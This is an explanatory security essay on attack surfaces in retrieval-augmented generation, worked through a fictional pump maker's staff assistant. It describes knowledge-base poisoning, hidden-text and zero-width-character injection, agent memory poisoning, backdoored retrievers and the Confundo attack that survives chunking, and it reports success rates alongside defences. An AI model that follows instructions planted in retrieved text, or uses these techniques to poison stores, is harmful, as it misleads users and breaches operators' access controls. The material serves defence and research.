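# Attack surfaces in retrieval-augmented generation, from document ingestion to the model's answer

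## How a retrieval-augmented system works and where trust changes hands

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches the passages in a document store that best match a question, and a language model writes its answer from the question and those passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Companies use RAG because a model's training data stop at some date and leave out their private documents, and retraining is expensive. The operator of a RAG system can update the documents instead, as Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*. They also credit retrieval with reducing hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements.

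Retrieval also creates security risks. A plain chatbot's answer depends on its training and what the user types, but a RAG system's answer also depends on whoever wrote the documents and on all the software that copied, split and ranked them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attacker doesn't need to touch the model or the prompt the user sees. Changing a document, or the search that finds it, can be enough.

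Wexcombe Pumps, an invented manufacturer, has an internal assistant that answers staff questions. The assistant's knowledge base, the set of documents it has indexed and can retrieve from, comes from three sources: the company's public support forum, where anyone with an email address can post; the staff wiki, which any employee can edit; and personnel files, which the human resources department writes and which only that department and the employee concerned may open. Employees sign in before asking questions. The assistant replies in a browser window with links to the pages it used, and on request it opens a ticket in the support queue.

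One evening a customer posts advice on the forum to hold the reset button for ten seconds if a P40 pump shows a pressure alarm after a power cut. The next morning a Wexcombe support agent asks the assistant how to clear a pressure alarm on a P40.

### From the forum post to the answer

Ingestion, which means collecting documents and extracting their text, happens before anyone asks a question. Wexcombe's ingestion program signs in to the forum, the wiki and the personnel system with its own account, which has permission to read everything in them. The forum post arrives as a web page with menus and buttons around one useful sentence, and the personnel files arrive as PDFs. The program discards the layout, keeps the text and usually cleans it, for example by removing duplicates and leftover web code.

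It then cuts the text into chunks, which the system indexes and retrieves as units. The cuts can fall at a fixed length, at the ends of sentences, or between the document's sections. Wu and colleagues suggest chunks of about 128 tokens (words or parts of words) for question answering and 512 for summarising long documents, though they say no general rule exists. The forum post is short enough to be a single chunk.

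Each chunk should carry metadata such as its source, owner, date and permitted readers. The system that stores a personnel file, for example, blocks most people from reading it. A chunk taken from that file is a copy outside that system, and only the metadata still connect it to the original restrictions.

An embedding model now turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Wexcombe rents its embedding model from an outside supplier, so the text of every chunk leaves the company's network at this step. The program writes the returned embeddings to a vector database, which stores them with their text and metadata and finds those nearest to a query.

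The support agent's question goes through the same embedding model. The retriever, the component that scores chunks against a query, compares the resulting vector with the stored ones. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) names cosine similarity as the most common measure:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,c)=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert}$$

Here **q** is the embedding of the query and **c** that of a chunk. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out the lengths of the two vectors, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. The retriever returns the k best chunks, called the top k. If C is the set of all chunks in the knowledge base, then

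$$R_k(q)=\underset{S\subseteq C,\;|S|=k}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{c\in S}\mathrm{sim}(q,c)$$

which is a formal way of writing "sort by score and keep the first k". Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. With three entries the arithmetic fits on paper. Let the agent's question have the embedding (1, 2, 2), whose length is 3, and let the store hold four chunks:

| Chunk | Embedding | Length | Dot product with query | Cosine similarity |
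|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post on resetting a P40 | (2, 3, 6) | 7 | 20 | 20/21 ≈ 0.95 |
| Wiki page: close the inlet valve before a reset | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 8 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Personnel note: warning to a technician who reset a P40 with the valve open | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 16 | 16/21 ≈ 0.76 |
| Wiki page: holiday calendar | (2, −2, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 2 the retriever returns the forum post and the wiki page. With k = 3 it also returns the disciplinary note, because neither formula takes into account who is asking. Ranking by the raw dot product would put the note (16) above the wiki page (8) and into the top two. An engineer could easily treat the choice of k and of the measure as tuning decisions, without thinking of personnel files.

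The retriever can score every chunk in a small store. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) used this exhaustive search because none of its collections exceeded 5,000 passages, and reserved an approximate index for collections of 100,000 passages or more. Approximate search is faster but sometimes misses a near neighbour. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two lists of results.

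A second model, the reranker, then reorders the candidates. The embedding model processed the query and each chunk separately. The usual kind of reranker, a cross-encoder, processes the query and one chunk together, which gives a better estimate of relevance but takes longer. It also cannot compute scores in advance, because each one depends on the query. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore limits it to a small candidate set, typically 20 to 100 chunks. The system keeps perhaps three or five of them. Wexcombe downloaded its reranker from a public repository and runs it on its own server.

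The surviving chunks join the context: all the text the language model receives for one answer, including the company's instructions and the agent's question. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write this last step as

$$y=G(q,D_q)$$

where G is the language model, D_q the retrieved text and y the answer. The compact notation hides an awkward fact about D_q. A stranger wrote one part of it and a colleague wrote another, and both now sit in the same stream of text as the company's own instructions. Wexcombe sends that stream to a language model hosted by a second supplier, and the agent reads the reply: close the inlet valve, then hold the reset button for ten seconds.

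The system in *Transforming LLMs into Efficient Cross-Encoders via Knowledge Distillation for RAG Reranking* (2026) is an ordinary example. It takes uploaded PDF, Word and text files, embeds them with an OpenAI model, stores them in the database Chroma, reranks results with a version of Meta's Llama 3 and answers with GPT-4o. Its main parts come from three organisations, not counting whoever wrote the documents.

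### What security means here

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A RAG system has many such points. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists the document collection, the embedding model, the context and the language model among the places where failures can begin.

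An attacker can damage integrity, confidentiality or availability, for which NIST's entry *information security* gives the standard definitions. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and someone who plants a false reset procedure in the index attacks it. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. The assistant breaches it if the disciplinary note appears in the support agent's answer. Availability means timely and reliable access, which an attacker harms by filling the forum with text that leads the assistant to refuse ordinary questions about the P40.

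A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties or components with different rights or reliability. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* says designers mark these points on their diagrams because requests that cross them often need authentication and authorisation, and the data may need validation or blocking. Marking a boundary does not defend it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* cites a stricter concept from Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, the "security boundary", which code and data cannot cross unless a security policy authorises it.

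At an enforced boundary, code outside the model blocks whatever a stated rule forbids, regardless of what the text contains. A statistical safeguard, such as a filter trained to spot suspicious documents, makes failure rarer but does not rule it out. The difference matters for RAG because many of its protections are themselves machine-learning models.

### Who wrote it, and who may read it

Integrity protection lets a reader check who wrote a text and whether anyone has altered it since. It usually relies on digital signatures, which, according to NIST's page *Digital Signatures*, give assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Access control instead determines which people and programs may read from or write to a given location.

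Access control and integrity can fail independently. If an employee opens a colleague's personnel file without permission, access control has failed even if every word in the file is authentic and every signature is valid. Conversely, the wiki's login rules may work perfectly while a fault in the extraction program drops the word "not" from a safety instruction. The indexed text then differs from what its author wrote, although no unauthorised person has changed it.

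Both can also hold when the text is wrong. Suppose the forum signs each post under the customer's verified name, and holding the reset button for ten seconds in fact damages the pressure sensor. The customer had the right to post and the signature verifies, but following the advice still damages the pump. C2PA (2025), which specifies signed histories for media files and documents, states that its credentials show that the recorded history is well formed, free from tampering and signed by a party on a known list, but not whether it is true. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) likewise states that verifying a credential does not imply that the claims in it are true.

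Provenance, the record of where a text came from, who wrote it and how it was changed, lets a reader give a forum post less weight than a page by the engineering department. But an embedding has no field for an author's name, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies vector search as a point where systems can lose provenance.

RAG also creates a weakness that ordinary signed documents do not have, because the store holds a vector with each text, and the vector determines when the text is retrieved. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) studies offline devices that receive both in signed update packages. The packages include the vectors because small machines compute them slowly. Embedding 950 passages took about 29 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. The signature proves who published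 the text and the vector, but not that the vector was computed from the text. A dishonest insider with the signing key can therefore attach a vector they have chosen to a harmless paragraph and steer it into answers where it does not belong, and a reviewer who reads the paragraph will find nothing wrong.

### The confused deputy

A classic access-control failure occurs when one program holds rights from several parties. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

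The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did and used that right for the user. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Filtering out the billing file's name would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler the output file together with the user's own right to write to it, and cannot do this for a file the user has no right to write to.

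A confused deputy is a privileged component misled into acting for someone with fewer rights. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the classical version fixable but language models a harder case, because attackers can hide instructions in the text the models process.

Wexcombe already has to worry about the classical version. Its ingestion account is allowed to read every personnel file, while the support agent is allowed to read only one. If the assistant retrieves with the account's rights instead of the agent's, the agent can ask an innocent question about pumps and receive the contents of other people's files.

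### Four positions for an attacker

Writing to a source takes the least effort. At Wexcombe it requires only a forum account, because the ingestion program brings the post into the company automatically. An employee can do the same by editing the wiki, and the edit will have more credibility than a forum post. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) catalogues 38 known attacks, 16 of which enter through documents.

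Someone who can only send queries cannot change the store but can learn from the answers. At Wexcombe this might be a curious employee or an outsider with a stolen password. Arzanipour and colleagues give a medical example, in which an attacker questions a hospital's assistant to find out whether a certain diagnosis appears in its records. The attacker can then learn something about a named patient even if the assistant never displays the record.

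Direct access to the store bypasses the retriever. A database administrator has this access, and a thief with a backup copy can read the store's contents. Write access is worse because an attacker can alter a chunk's text, embedding or metadata separately. For example, an attacker can open a personnel chunk to the whole staff by changing its permitted-readers field, without altering the text.

An attacker is least visible when they control a component of the system. Wexcombe's embedding supplier receives the text of every chunk and every question, and the numbers it returns determine the ranking. The publisher of the reranker that Wexcombe downloaded can also influence the ranking. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that train a hidden trigger into a retriever, so that it behaves normally until a query contains a signal the attacker chose.

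An attacker's knowledge of the system is separate from their access to it. A former employee has no more access to the forum than any stranger, but remembers the wiki's wording and which questions support agents ask, so their posts will be much better targeted.

### Wexcombe's boundaries in order

Nouyep and colleagues identify two trust boundaries as essential, one where outside documents enter the system and one where the system adds retrieved passages to the model's prompt. Wexcombe has more, partly because it rents two of its models and because administrators can open the database. The boundaries appear below in the order that the forum post and the agent's question reach them, except that administrators' access is listed beside the database.

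| | Boundary | What crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authors to sources | Customers' posts, employees' wiki edits, personnel records from human resources |
| 2 | Sources to ingestion program | Files and their lists of permitted readers, read through one account |
| 3 | Ingestion program to embedding supplier | The text of every chunk goes out, embeddings come back |
| 4 | Ingestion program to vector database | Text, embeddings and metadata |
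| 5 | Administrators to vector database | Direct reads and edits, backups, deletions |
| 6 | Employee to assistant | The question and the employee's signed-in identity |
| 7 | Assistant to embedding supplier | The text of the question goes out, its embedding comes back |
| 8 | Retriever to vector database | The query's embedding and any filter on readers go in, the top k chunks come back |
| 9 | Retriever to reranker | The question and candidate chunks go in, a new order comes back |
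| 10 | Assistant to language model | Company instructions, the question and chunks by authors with different rights |
| 11 | Language model to browser and ticket queue | The answer, its links and the text of any ticket |

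## Document ingestion: who can write to the knowledge base

Anyone who can write to one of the ingestion program's sources can write to the knowledge base, because the program copies in whatever it finds there. At Wexcombe, only the administrators and the program have passwords for the vector database, but customers can add text to it by posting on the forum, which is one of the sources. The database's access log records those writes under the program's account, so it doesn't identify the customers.

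Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for adding content to a knowledge base to change later answers. *DenialRAG* (2026) reviews earlier attacks that needed only one document to produce a wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

### Each source brings its own writers

Uploads are harder to control than they look, because the employee who signs in and chooses a file often didn't write it. If a recruiter at Wexcombe uploads a job applicant's CV, text the applicant wrote enters the index. That text can mislead only the recruiter if it goes into an index used only for the recruiter's own questions, but in the shared index it can reach everyone.

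A web crawler follows links from a list of starting addresses. The operator picks the addresses, but the site owners and anyone they allow to post comments or reviews decide what the pages contain. Owners can also change a page after the operator has looked at it, and the crawler will fetch the new version on its next visit. If an owner lets a listed domain name lapse, whoever buys it controls what the crawler fetches from that address.

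An email connector indexes a mailbox, so anyone who knows the address can add text to the knowledge base. Spam filters don't help much because they are designed to catch fraud and unwanted advertising, not a polite message with wrong advice about pump valves.

It is harder to know who can write to a shared drive, because no single person sets the permissions. Employees share folders with contractors, create links that let anyone edit, and accept folders that outsiders share with them. If a connector indexes everything its account can open, the set of people who can write to the knowledge base can change whenever someone shares a file or folder.

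Everyone knows that strangers write on a public forum, but their posts are harder to recognise when another source displays them. Suppose Wexcombe's wiki has a page that displays the latest forum threads. Even if the company removed the forum from the ingestion program's list, the posts would still be ingested, labelled "staff wiki".

### Stored conversations and agent memory

An attacker who can only ask questions normally cannot change the store, unless the system saves conversations or its own answers and retrieves them later. Wexcombe's assistant opens tickets in the support queue. If the company adds that queue to the index, the assistant's answers become documents, and a wrong answer about the P40 can be retrieved as evidence that looks like a company record. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could also cause it.

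Researchers have studied the problem mostly in agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search and keep a memory between sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes the memory with two operations:

$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t),\qquad c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$$

M_t is the memory after session t, and τ_t is the full record of that session, including tool results. The update U combines M_{t−1} and τ_t to produce M_t. When the user makes a request x_t, the retrieval step ρ looks up relevant memories c_t in M_{t−1}. Suppose an attacker plants a false statement on a web page that the agent reads in session 3. The statement enters τ_3, and U may write it into M_3. From session 4 on, any request can retrieve it without further action by the attacker. The benchmark's attacker cannot tamper with the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool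 result.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which agents write to memory and six classes of attack that use them. Agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. This creates a trade-off, because people want assistants that remember more. The paper also finds that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover these attacks.

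Getting a false memory stored seems to be easy. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents, web pages and code repositories to make assistants save invented facts about their users, succeeding in up to 99.8% of attempts with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. These rates cover only storage. The system must still retrieve the memory in a later conversation and then act on it. But the memory can remain stored until a suitable question comes up, so the attack doesn't have to work immediately.

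Letting a language model select what an agent remembers reduces the risk of poisoning but can't rule it out. Real memory systems extract what seems worth keeping and often paraphrase it. *MemPoison* (2026) acknowledges that this defeats earlier attacks, which relied on an exact string of trigger words surviving, but it presents a new attack designed to get past the selection through harmless-looking conversation. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a related attack called MINJA, in which the agent carries out a malicious plan and then saves it as a record of past work. A later session would find that plan in the agent's own history, where few people would think to look for an outsider's text.

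### What a person sees and what the parser extracts

A document file contains characters and instructions for displaying them, such as font, size, colour and position. A PDF viewer or web browser uses both. A parser, the part of the ingestion program that extracts text, mainly needs the characters and may discard most of the display instructions. It can therefore extract text that those instructions made invisible to a person viewing the document.

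A parts supplier might send Wexcombe a PDF manual to which somebody has added a sentence in zero-size or fully transparent text. An engineer who opens the manual sees an ordinary page and approves it. The parser then extracts all the characters as plain text, including the hidden sentence, without marking which words were visible. Weeks later, a support agent gets an answer based on that sentence, follows the link to check it, and can't see the sentence on the page.

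Such text can also sit beyond the edge of the page or match the colour of its background. It can be placed in a file's metadata fields for titles, authors and comments, which some parsers append to the body. Web pages also contain hidden text for legitimate reasons, such as the image descriptions that screen readers read to blind users, so a parser that deleted all hidden text would lose useful information.

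The extracted text can also be damaged when the visible text looks fine. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Inserting one in the middle of "P40" leaves the word looking the same but changes the string that a keyword search compares. Lookalike characters have a similar effect, since the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" are different characters with nearly identical shapes. Other control characters reverse the direction of text, so its order on the screen differs from its order in the file. An attacker who can edit the wiki could use these characters to make the correct valve instructions hard to find, and a colleague checking the page would see nothing wrong.

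*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tests poisoning attacks on data loaders, the components that open files and extract their text. It describes nine classes of attack and two ways of delivering them: content injection, which adds hidden text, and content obfuscation, which corrupts existing text. Its toolkit applies 19 techniques to Word, HTML and PDF files. Across 357 scenarios with five popular loaders, 74.4% of attempts achieved the attacker's goal. The paper also reports high success rates in tests on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants.

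The 74.4% figure pools all three file formats, so a company that ingests only Word files cannot use it to estimate its own risk. The researchers also constructed the scenarios, and a sentence that gets through the loader must still be in one of the retrieved chunks. Even so, the loader did not stop the manipulation in about three out of four cases.

Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, the code that accompanies the study, has working versions of zero-size and transparent text, but lists text that matches the background colour, off-page text and metadata as unfinished. It also includes a scanner for defenders. The scanner's list of detectable techniques covers zero-width characters, lookalike characters, added accents and reversed text, but not zero-size or transparent text.

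### Cleaning web pages before indexing

An operator can sanitise and normalise a page before indexing it. Sanitising removes hidden and off-screen elements from the page's code, along with risky attributes. Normalising converts unusual characters to standard ones and removes zero-width characters. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested both with OpenRAG-Soc, a benchmark of 6,200 pages in the style of social media. Each attack page carried an instruction to the model, and an attack succeeded if the model followed it. Even for the results in the first column below, the prompt told the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text.

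| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | Sanitised | Normalised | Both, plus a citation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
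| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each method works against text hidden in one kind of place and does almost nothing elsewhere. An operator who installs only a sanitiser gets almost no protection against text hidden with zero-width characters. Neither method made any real difference against text hidden in screen-reader labels.

Cleaning accounts for only part of the reduction in the last column, because that setting also required the model, when answering, to rewrite any sentence that didn't cite a retrieved passage. With the better of the two cleaning methods in each row, the average is about 10%. As a rough estimate, then, the citation rule accounts for the drop from 10% to under 5%, and an operator who cleans pages at ingestion without that rule should expect a figure nearer 10%.

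Guo and Wei also ran the test on 2,350 real blogs, product documents and forum pages, with a set of attacks adapted to get past the defences. The attack success rate rose from 12.0% to 15.8% with sanitising and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all defences on. They leave testing against attackers who know the exact prompt to future work. The models were fairly small or old, such as Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, so the absolute rates may be a poor guide to current systems. The pattern across the rows should hold for longer, because whether a sanitiser deletes a hidden element does not depend on the language model.

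Sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, normalising added 5, and the two together lowered the share of answerable questions by about two percentage points. These effects are small enough that there is little excuse for leaving either step out. But about half of the attacks that still got through all the defences were plain visible commands in the body of the page, which removing hidden text will not stop. NFKC, the standard form of normalisation that Guo and Wei used, converts full-width letters to ordinary ones but leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged. Stripping all zero-width characters also damages Persian text, which needs some of them.

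A stricter method is to render each page as an image, run character recognition on it, and compare the result with the extracted text. A person would review files with large differences. This is slower and introduces recognition errors, but it checks directly for differences between visible and extracted text instead of looking for known tricks.

### Parsers that open hostile files

A parser that works correctly can still pass on bad text, but the parser itself can also have bugs that a malicious file could exploit. PDF, Word and email formats are complicated, the code that reads them is large, and the ingestion program runs that code on files from strangers without any user action.

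Apache Tika is an open-source program that extracts text from many file formats. In August 2025 the Apache Software Foundation disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-54988, in how Tika handles a type of form embedded in PDFs. The form is written in XML, which lets a document refer to content stored elsewhere, and Tika followed such references. A crafted PDF could therefore make the server read sensitive data or send requests to machines inside the company's network. In a second notice in December, CVE-2025-66516, the foundation explained that the flaw was in Tika's core library. The first notice had named the PDF module, so teams that had updated only that module were still exposed.

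According to the vulnerability record CVE-2025-64712, a malicious Outlook message with attachments could cause Unstructured, a Python library that prepares documents for language models, to write or overwrite arbitrary files on the server. The flaw affects versions before 0.18.18. If a company uses an affected version to index a public mailbox, an attacker only has to send it such a message.

No filter on the extracted text would have stopped either attack, because the harm happens during extraction, but isolating the parser would limit it. Wexcombe's ingestion program currently signs in to the personnel system and parses forum pages in the same process, so a stranger who took over the parser through a forum attachment could read every personnel file. The company should split the program into two processes. The first would hold the passwords, download files and pass them to the second, which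 would parse them with no passwords, no network connection and no access to the rest of the disk. The operating system would enforce these limits whatever the file contained. A hijacked parser could still return false text for the current file, and for later files too unless the operator restarted it from a clean copy each time.

### What admission controls enforce

The simplest control on content is an allowlist of sources from which the program may ingest documents. Code can enforce it completely, provided the crawler checks the final address after any redirects as well as the starting address. The list restricts where documents come from, but not what they say. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) builds its threat model on this distinction. In that model, ingestion reliably ties each document to a source identifier, but the attacker controls what the documents say in any source they own or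 have broken into. Wexcombe's allowlist, for example, would include its own forum, where users write the posts.

Requiring authors to sign in lets operators judge a document by the account that wrote it, rather than only by where it is stored. A wiki can refuse edits from anyone without a staff login and record which account made each change. This keeps out customers with bad advice, but not an engineer with a grudge or an attacker who has stolen an employee's password. The wiki would record the attacker's edits as the employee's.

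Signatures carry the author's identity along with the document, so the ingestion program doesn't have to trust every server in between. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), a design for government agencies, borrows the idea from software distribution, where signed records show who built a program and from what. Each document arrives with a content hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, and a signature that covers the hash, the source's name and the time. The program rejects documents without a valid signature. The signature does not cover the document's trust level, which ranges from 1.0 for federal law down to 0.1 for unsigned material, so the program has to look it up by source name in its own list.

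Patil's program strips hidden text before it computes the hash, so a signed file still verifies after someone adds an invisible sentence to it. This is harmless as long as the system also indexes the stripped text. But if an engineer verifies the stripped version and then passes the original file to a different parser, the invisible sentence enters the knowledge base with a valid signature.

Patil tested signed admission on 500 Wikipedia passages with 63 attack documents. On its own, it blocked every unsigned document, every forgery and every file with hidden text. It did not lower the success rate of insiders with valid keys, which was 8%, or 11% if they adapted to the defence, the same as with no protection. The test replaced real signatures with a code that is created and checked using one shared secret, so it covered the accept-or-reject logic but not the harder task of keeping private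 keys safe.

Few organisations can demand signatures on everything. For a store where only a fraction p of the documents is signed, Patil offers a bound on the attack success rate (ASR) of outsiders:

$$\mathrm{ASR}\le(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{baseline}}$$

With 99,000 signed documents and 1,000 unsigned forum posts, p is 0.99, and by the formula an attack that succeeds 90% of the time without protection should now succeed at most 0.9% of the time. That bound looks far too low if the forum stays open, because the retriever picks chunks by similarity to the question, not in proportion to each source's share of the store. Patil's introduction cites PoisonedRAG, an attack in which five planted texts among millions of documents succeeded more than 90% of the time. A few well-aimed posts about the P40 would fit easily into the unsigned 1%. The bound does hold at p = 1, and if the program rejects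 every new unsigned document, the outsider fails whatever p is.

Patil adds content checks to catch insiders. The main one flags a new document that is close in topic to a trusted document but not identical to it, because it may contradict the original. With all the checks on, no attack by a newly added document succeeded in 200 queries, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 1.9%. The checks are statistical safeguards that assume the existing store is clean. When Patil poisoned 5% of it beforehand, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time. The main check could also flag a genuine correction to a manual, which is close in topic to the old version and contradicts it. Patil answers that real policy changes usually appear in several documents. That may be true of federal agencies, but at Wexcombe a corrected valve procedure might appear on only one wiki page.

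Human review leaves judgements about content to people, who should probably make them. For it to work, the reviewer has to read the extracted text, not the formatted PDF, for the reasons given above. *D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) turns review into a formal vote. Experts in a subject form a community with its own database. A member proposes a document, the others vote on it, and cryptography hides the proposer's name and the individual votes, as in double-blind peer review. If the vote passes, the document enters the database, and hashes of the document and its sources go into a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member can rewrite.

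The ledger keeps out any document without a successful vote, and anyone who compares hashes can detect a later change. Judging whether a document is true is left to the voters, who may be mistaken or may collude. The experiments covered speed, scale and how well language models rank documents, so they offer no evidence that expert voters would catch a skilled forgery. Hiding the proposer's name protects junior members from their seniors, but presumably also makes people who repeatedly submit bad documents harder to identify. *TrustRAG* (2026) similarly has a committee score each document's credibility and stops without answering if the cryptographic records don't match, but the scores are still the committee's opinion.

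Approval must also apply only to the version the reviewer saw. In Patil's tests, insiders who modified a document already in the store succeeded 17.5% of the time even with all the checks switched on, because the checks ran only on new documents. The proposed remedy, hash pinning, records a document's hash at approval and rejects any text that no longer matches it. This protects the document's integrity as long as no one who can edit the text can also edit the list of hashes.

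Proof-Carrying Answers, a protocol by Shivani Shukla and Himanshu Joshi, extends the idea to the model's answer. It gives each chunk a cryptographic code at ingestion, so that an answer can be traced to the chunks behind it. Xu and colleagues, who found only four defences that work mainly on the knowledge base itself, list it beside D-RAG. The speaker in Mindstone's *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, a talk on the method, says it reveals tampering that happens after the system has committed to a text but cannot help with text that was already corrupt. The speaker hopes it will stop 58 to 60% of attacks and expects the rest to need other defences.

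*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed four vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, and found that none provides cryptographic provenance for the documents its retrieval service searches. Their services do return links to sources, but the model generates those citations, and they would not reveal that someone had altered the text.

Quarantine is less ambitious, and most companies could set it up in a week or two. New documents stay in a separate index that the assistant has no permission to search until someone releases them. Wexcombe could hold forum posts there until a support engineer has read the extracted text. The database enforces the separation, but catching a malicious post depends on how carefully the engineer reads. An engineer with two hundred posts to read will approve some of them out of habit, and a customer's fix for a new fault would reach the support team a day late. The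 same method would suit agent memory, where the system would hold back anything the agent learned from an outside page until the user confirms it, though many users will probably click "yes" without reading.

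## Chunking and embedding: what is lost and what leaks

Once the ingestion program has extracted a document's text, it cuts the text into chunks, and a cut can separate a statement from everything that tells a reader how far to trust it. Suppose Wexcombe's wiki holds a short service bulletin and the program cuts it in two:

| Chunk | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | Service bulletin 14, engineering department, March 2021. Replaced by bulletin 22. For service engineers only. Applies only to P40 pumps with a steel valve. |
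| 2 | To clear a pressure alarm, hold the reset button for ten seconds. The pump restarts at full pressure. |

A support agent who asks how to clear a pressure alarm will probably get chunk 2, because it is closer to the question. The chunk doesn't include an author, a date, or any indication that the engineers have withdrawn the procedure or that it never applied to plastic valves. The agent also shouldn't have received it, because they are not a service engineer.

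Larger chunks help only up to a point. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) says that overly small chunks break up the meaning of a text and overly large ones scatter the model's attention. A 200-page manual may state its scope only on page 1, and no sensible chunk size will put that sentence in the same chunk as text from page 140.

### What every chunk should inherit

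The ingestion program should copy the document's identifier, version, author, date and permitted readers into the metadata of every chunk. The list of readers is usually stored in the source system, not in the text, so the program has to fetch it separately. The database can enforce the presence of a list by rejecting any chunk whose readers field is empty, but it can't verify that the list is correct.

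The language model may receive only a chunk's text, so the program should keep qualifiers with that text by repeating the title and the "applies only to" line at the top of each chunk.

Some chunks draw on several sections with different readers. The safe rule is to admit only people who may read all of them:

$$\mathrm{readers}(c)=\bigcap_{s\in \mathrm{sources}(c)}\mathrm{readers}(s)$$

Suppose human resources writes one letter about two technicians, and each technician may read only the section about themselves. A chunk that spans both sections may then go only to readers permitted to see both, which here means human resources. If the program instead allowed everyone on either section's list of permitted readers, each technician could read about the other. The same rule suits summaries that a system writes from several documents. These permission labels have no effect unless the retriever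 filters on them.

### Poison that survives the cut

Chunking also breaks up malicious text, which can make a system look safer than it is. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that much of the reported success of earlier poisoning attacks came from testing on documents too short to need splitting. In longer documents, chunking often split the planted text in two and made it much less effective. In most of those attacks, the attacker also assumed that the victim would type a question exactly as anticipated. Rewording the question cut the attacks' success by a further 40 to 50%.

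Confundo addresses both problems. Its attacker can't see or query the target system and can only get a document ingested. Hu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6b, to write the planted text. A text earned a high reward in training if stand-in retrievers scored it as similar to the question and a stand-in language model gave the attacker's answer after reading it. The training repeated this test with several rewordings of the question. It also cut each text at a random point, scored both pieces and used the better score, which favours texts that still work after a cut. Training also rewarded fluent writing, which makes the text harder to filter out.

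The main test used chunks of 128 tokens, the top three chunks per question, and Llama 3 8B as the language model. On questions about the Harry Potter books, Confundo produced the attacker's wrong answer 88% of the time with one planted text per question. AuthChain, the best of the earlier attacks, succeeded 54% of the time. Rewording the questions lowered Confundo's success rate by only 7%. Without the training for cuts and rewordings, its success rate fell to 59%, so that training accounts for most of its lead over AuthChain.

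Longer attack texts are also more likely to be split between chunks. AuthChain's texts average 115 words and Confundo's 31. Hu and colleagues equate 40 tokens with about 32 words, so an average AuthChain text is roughly 143 tokens, and a splitter with a 128-token limit has to cut it. A 40-token text has 39 gaps where a cut could fall. With a cut every 128 tokens, a text that short at a random position stays whole about 70% of the time (1 − 39/128). Many systems also overlap neighbouring chunks to avoid losing sentences, and an overlap of 40 tokens guarantees that at least one chunk contains the whole 40-token text.

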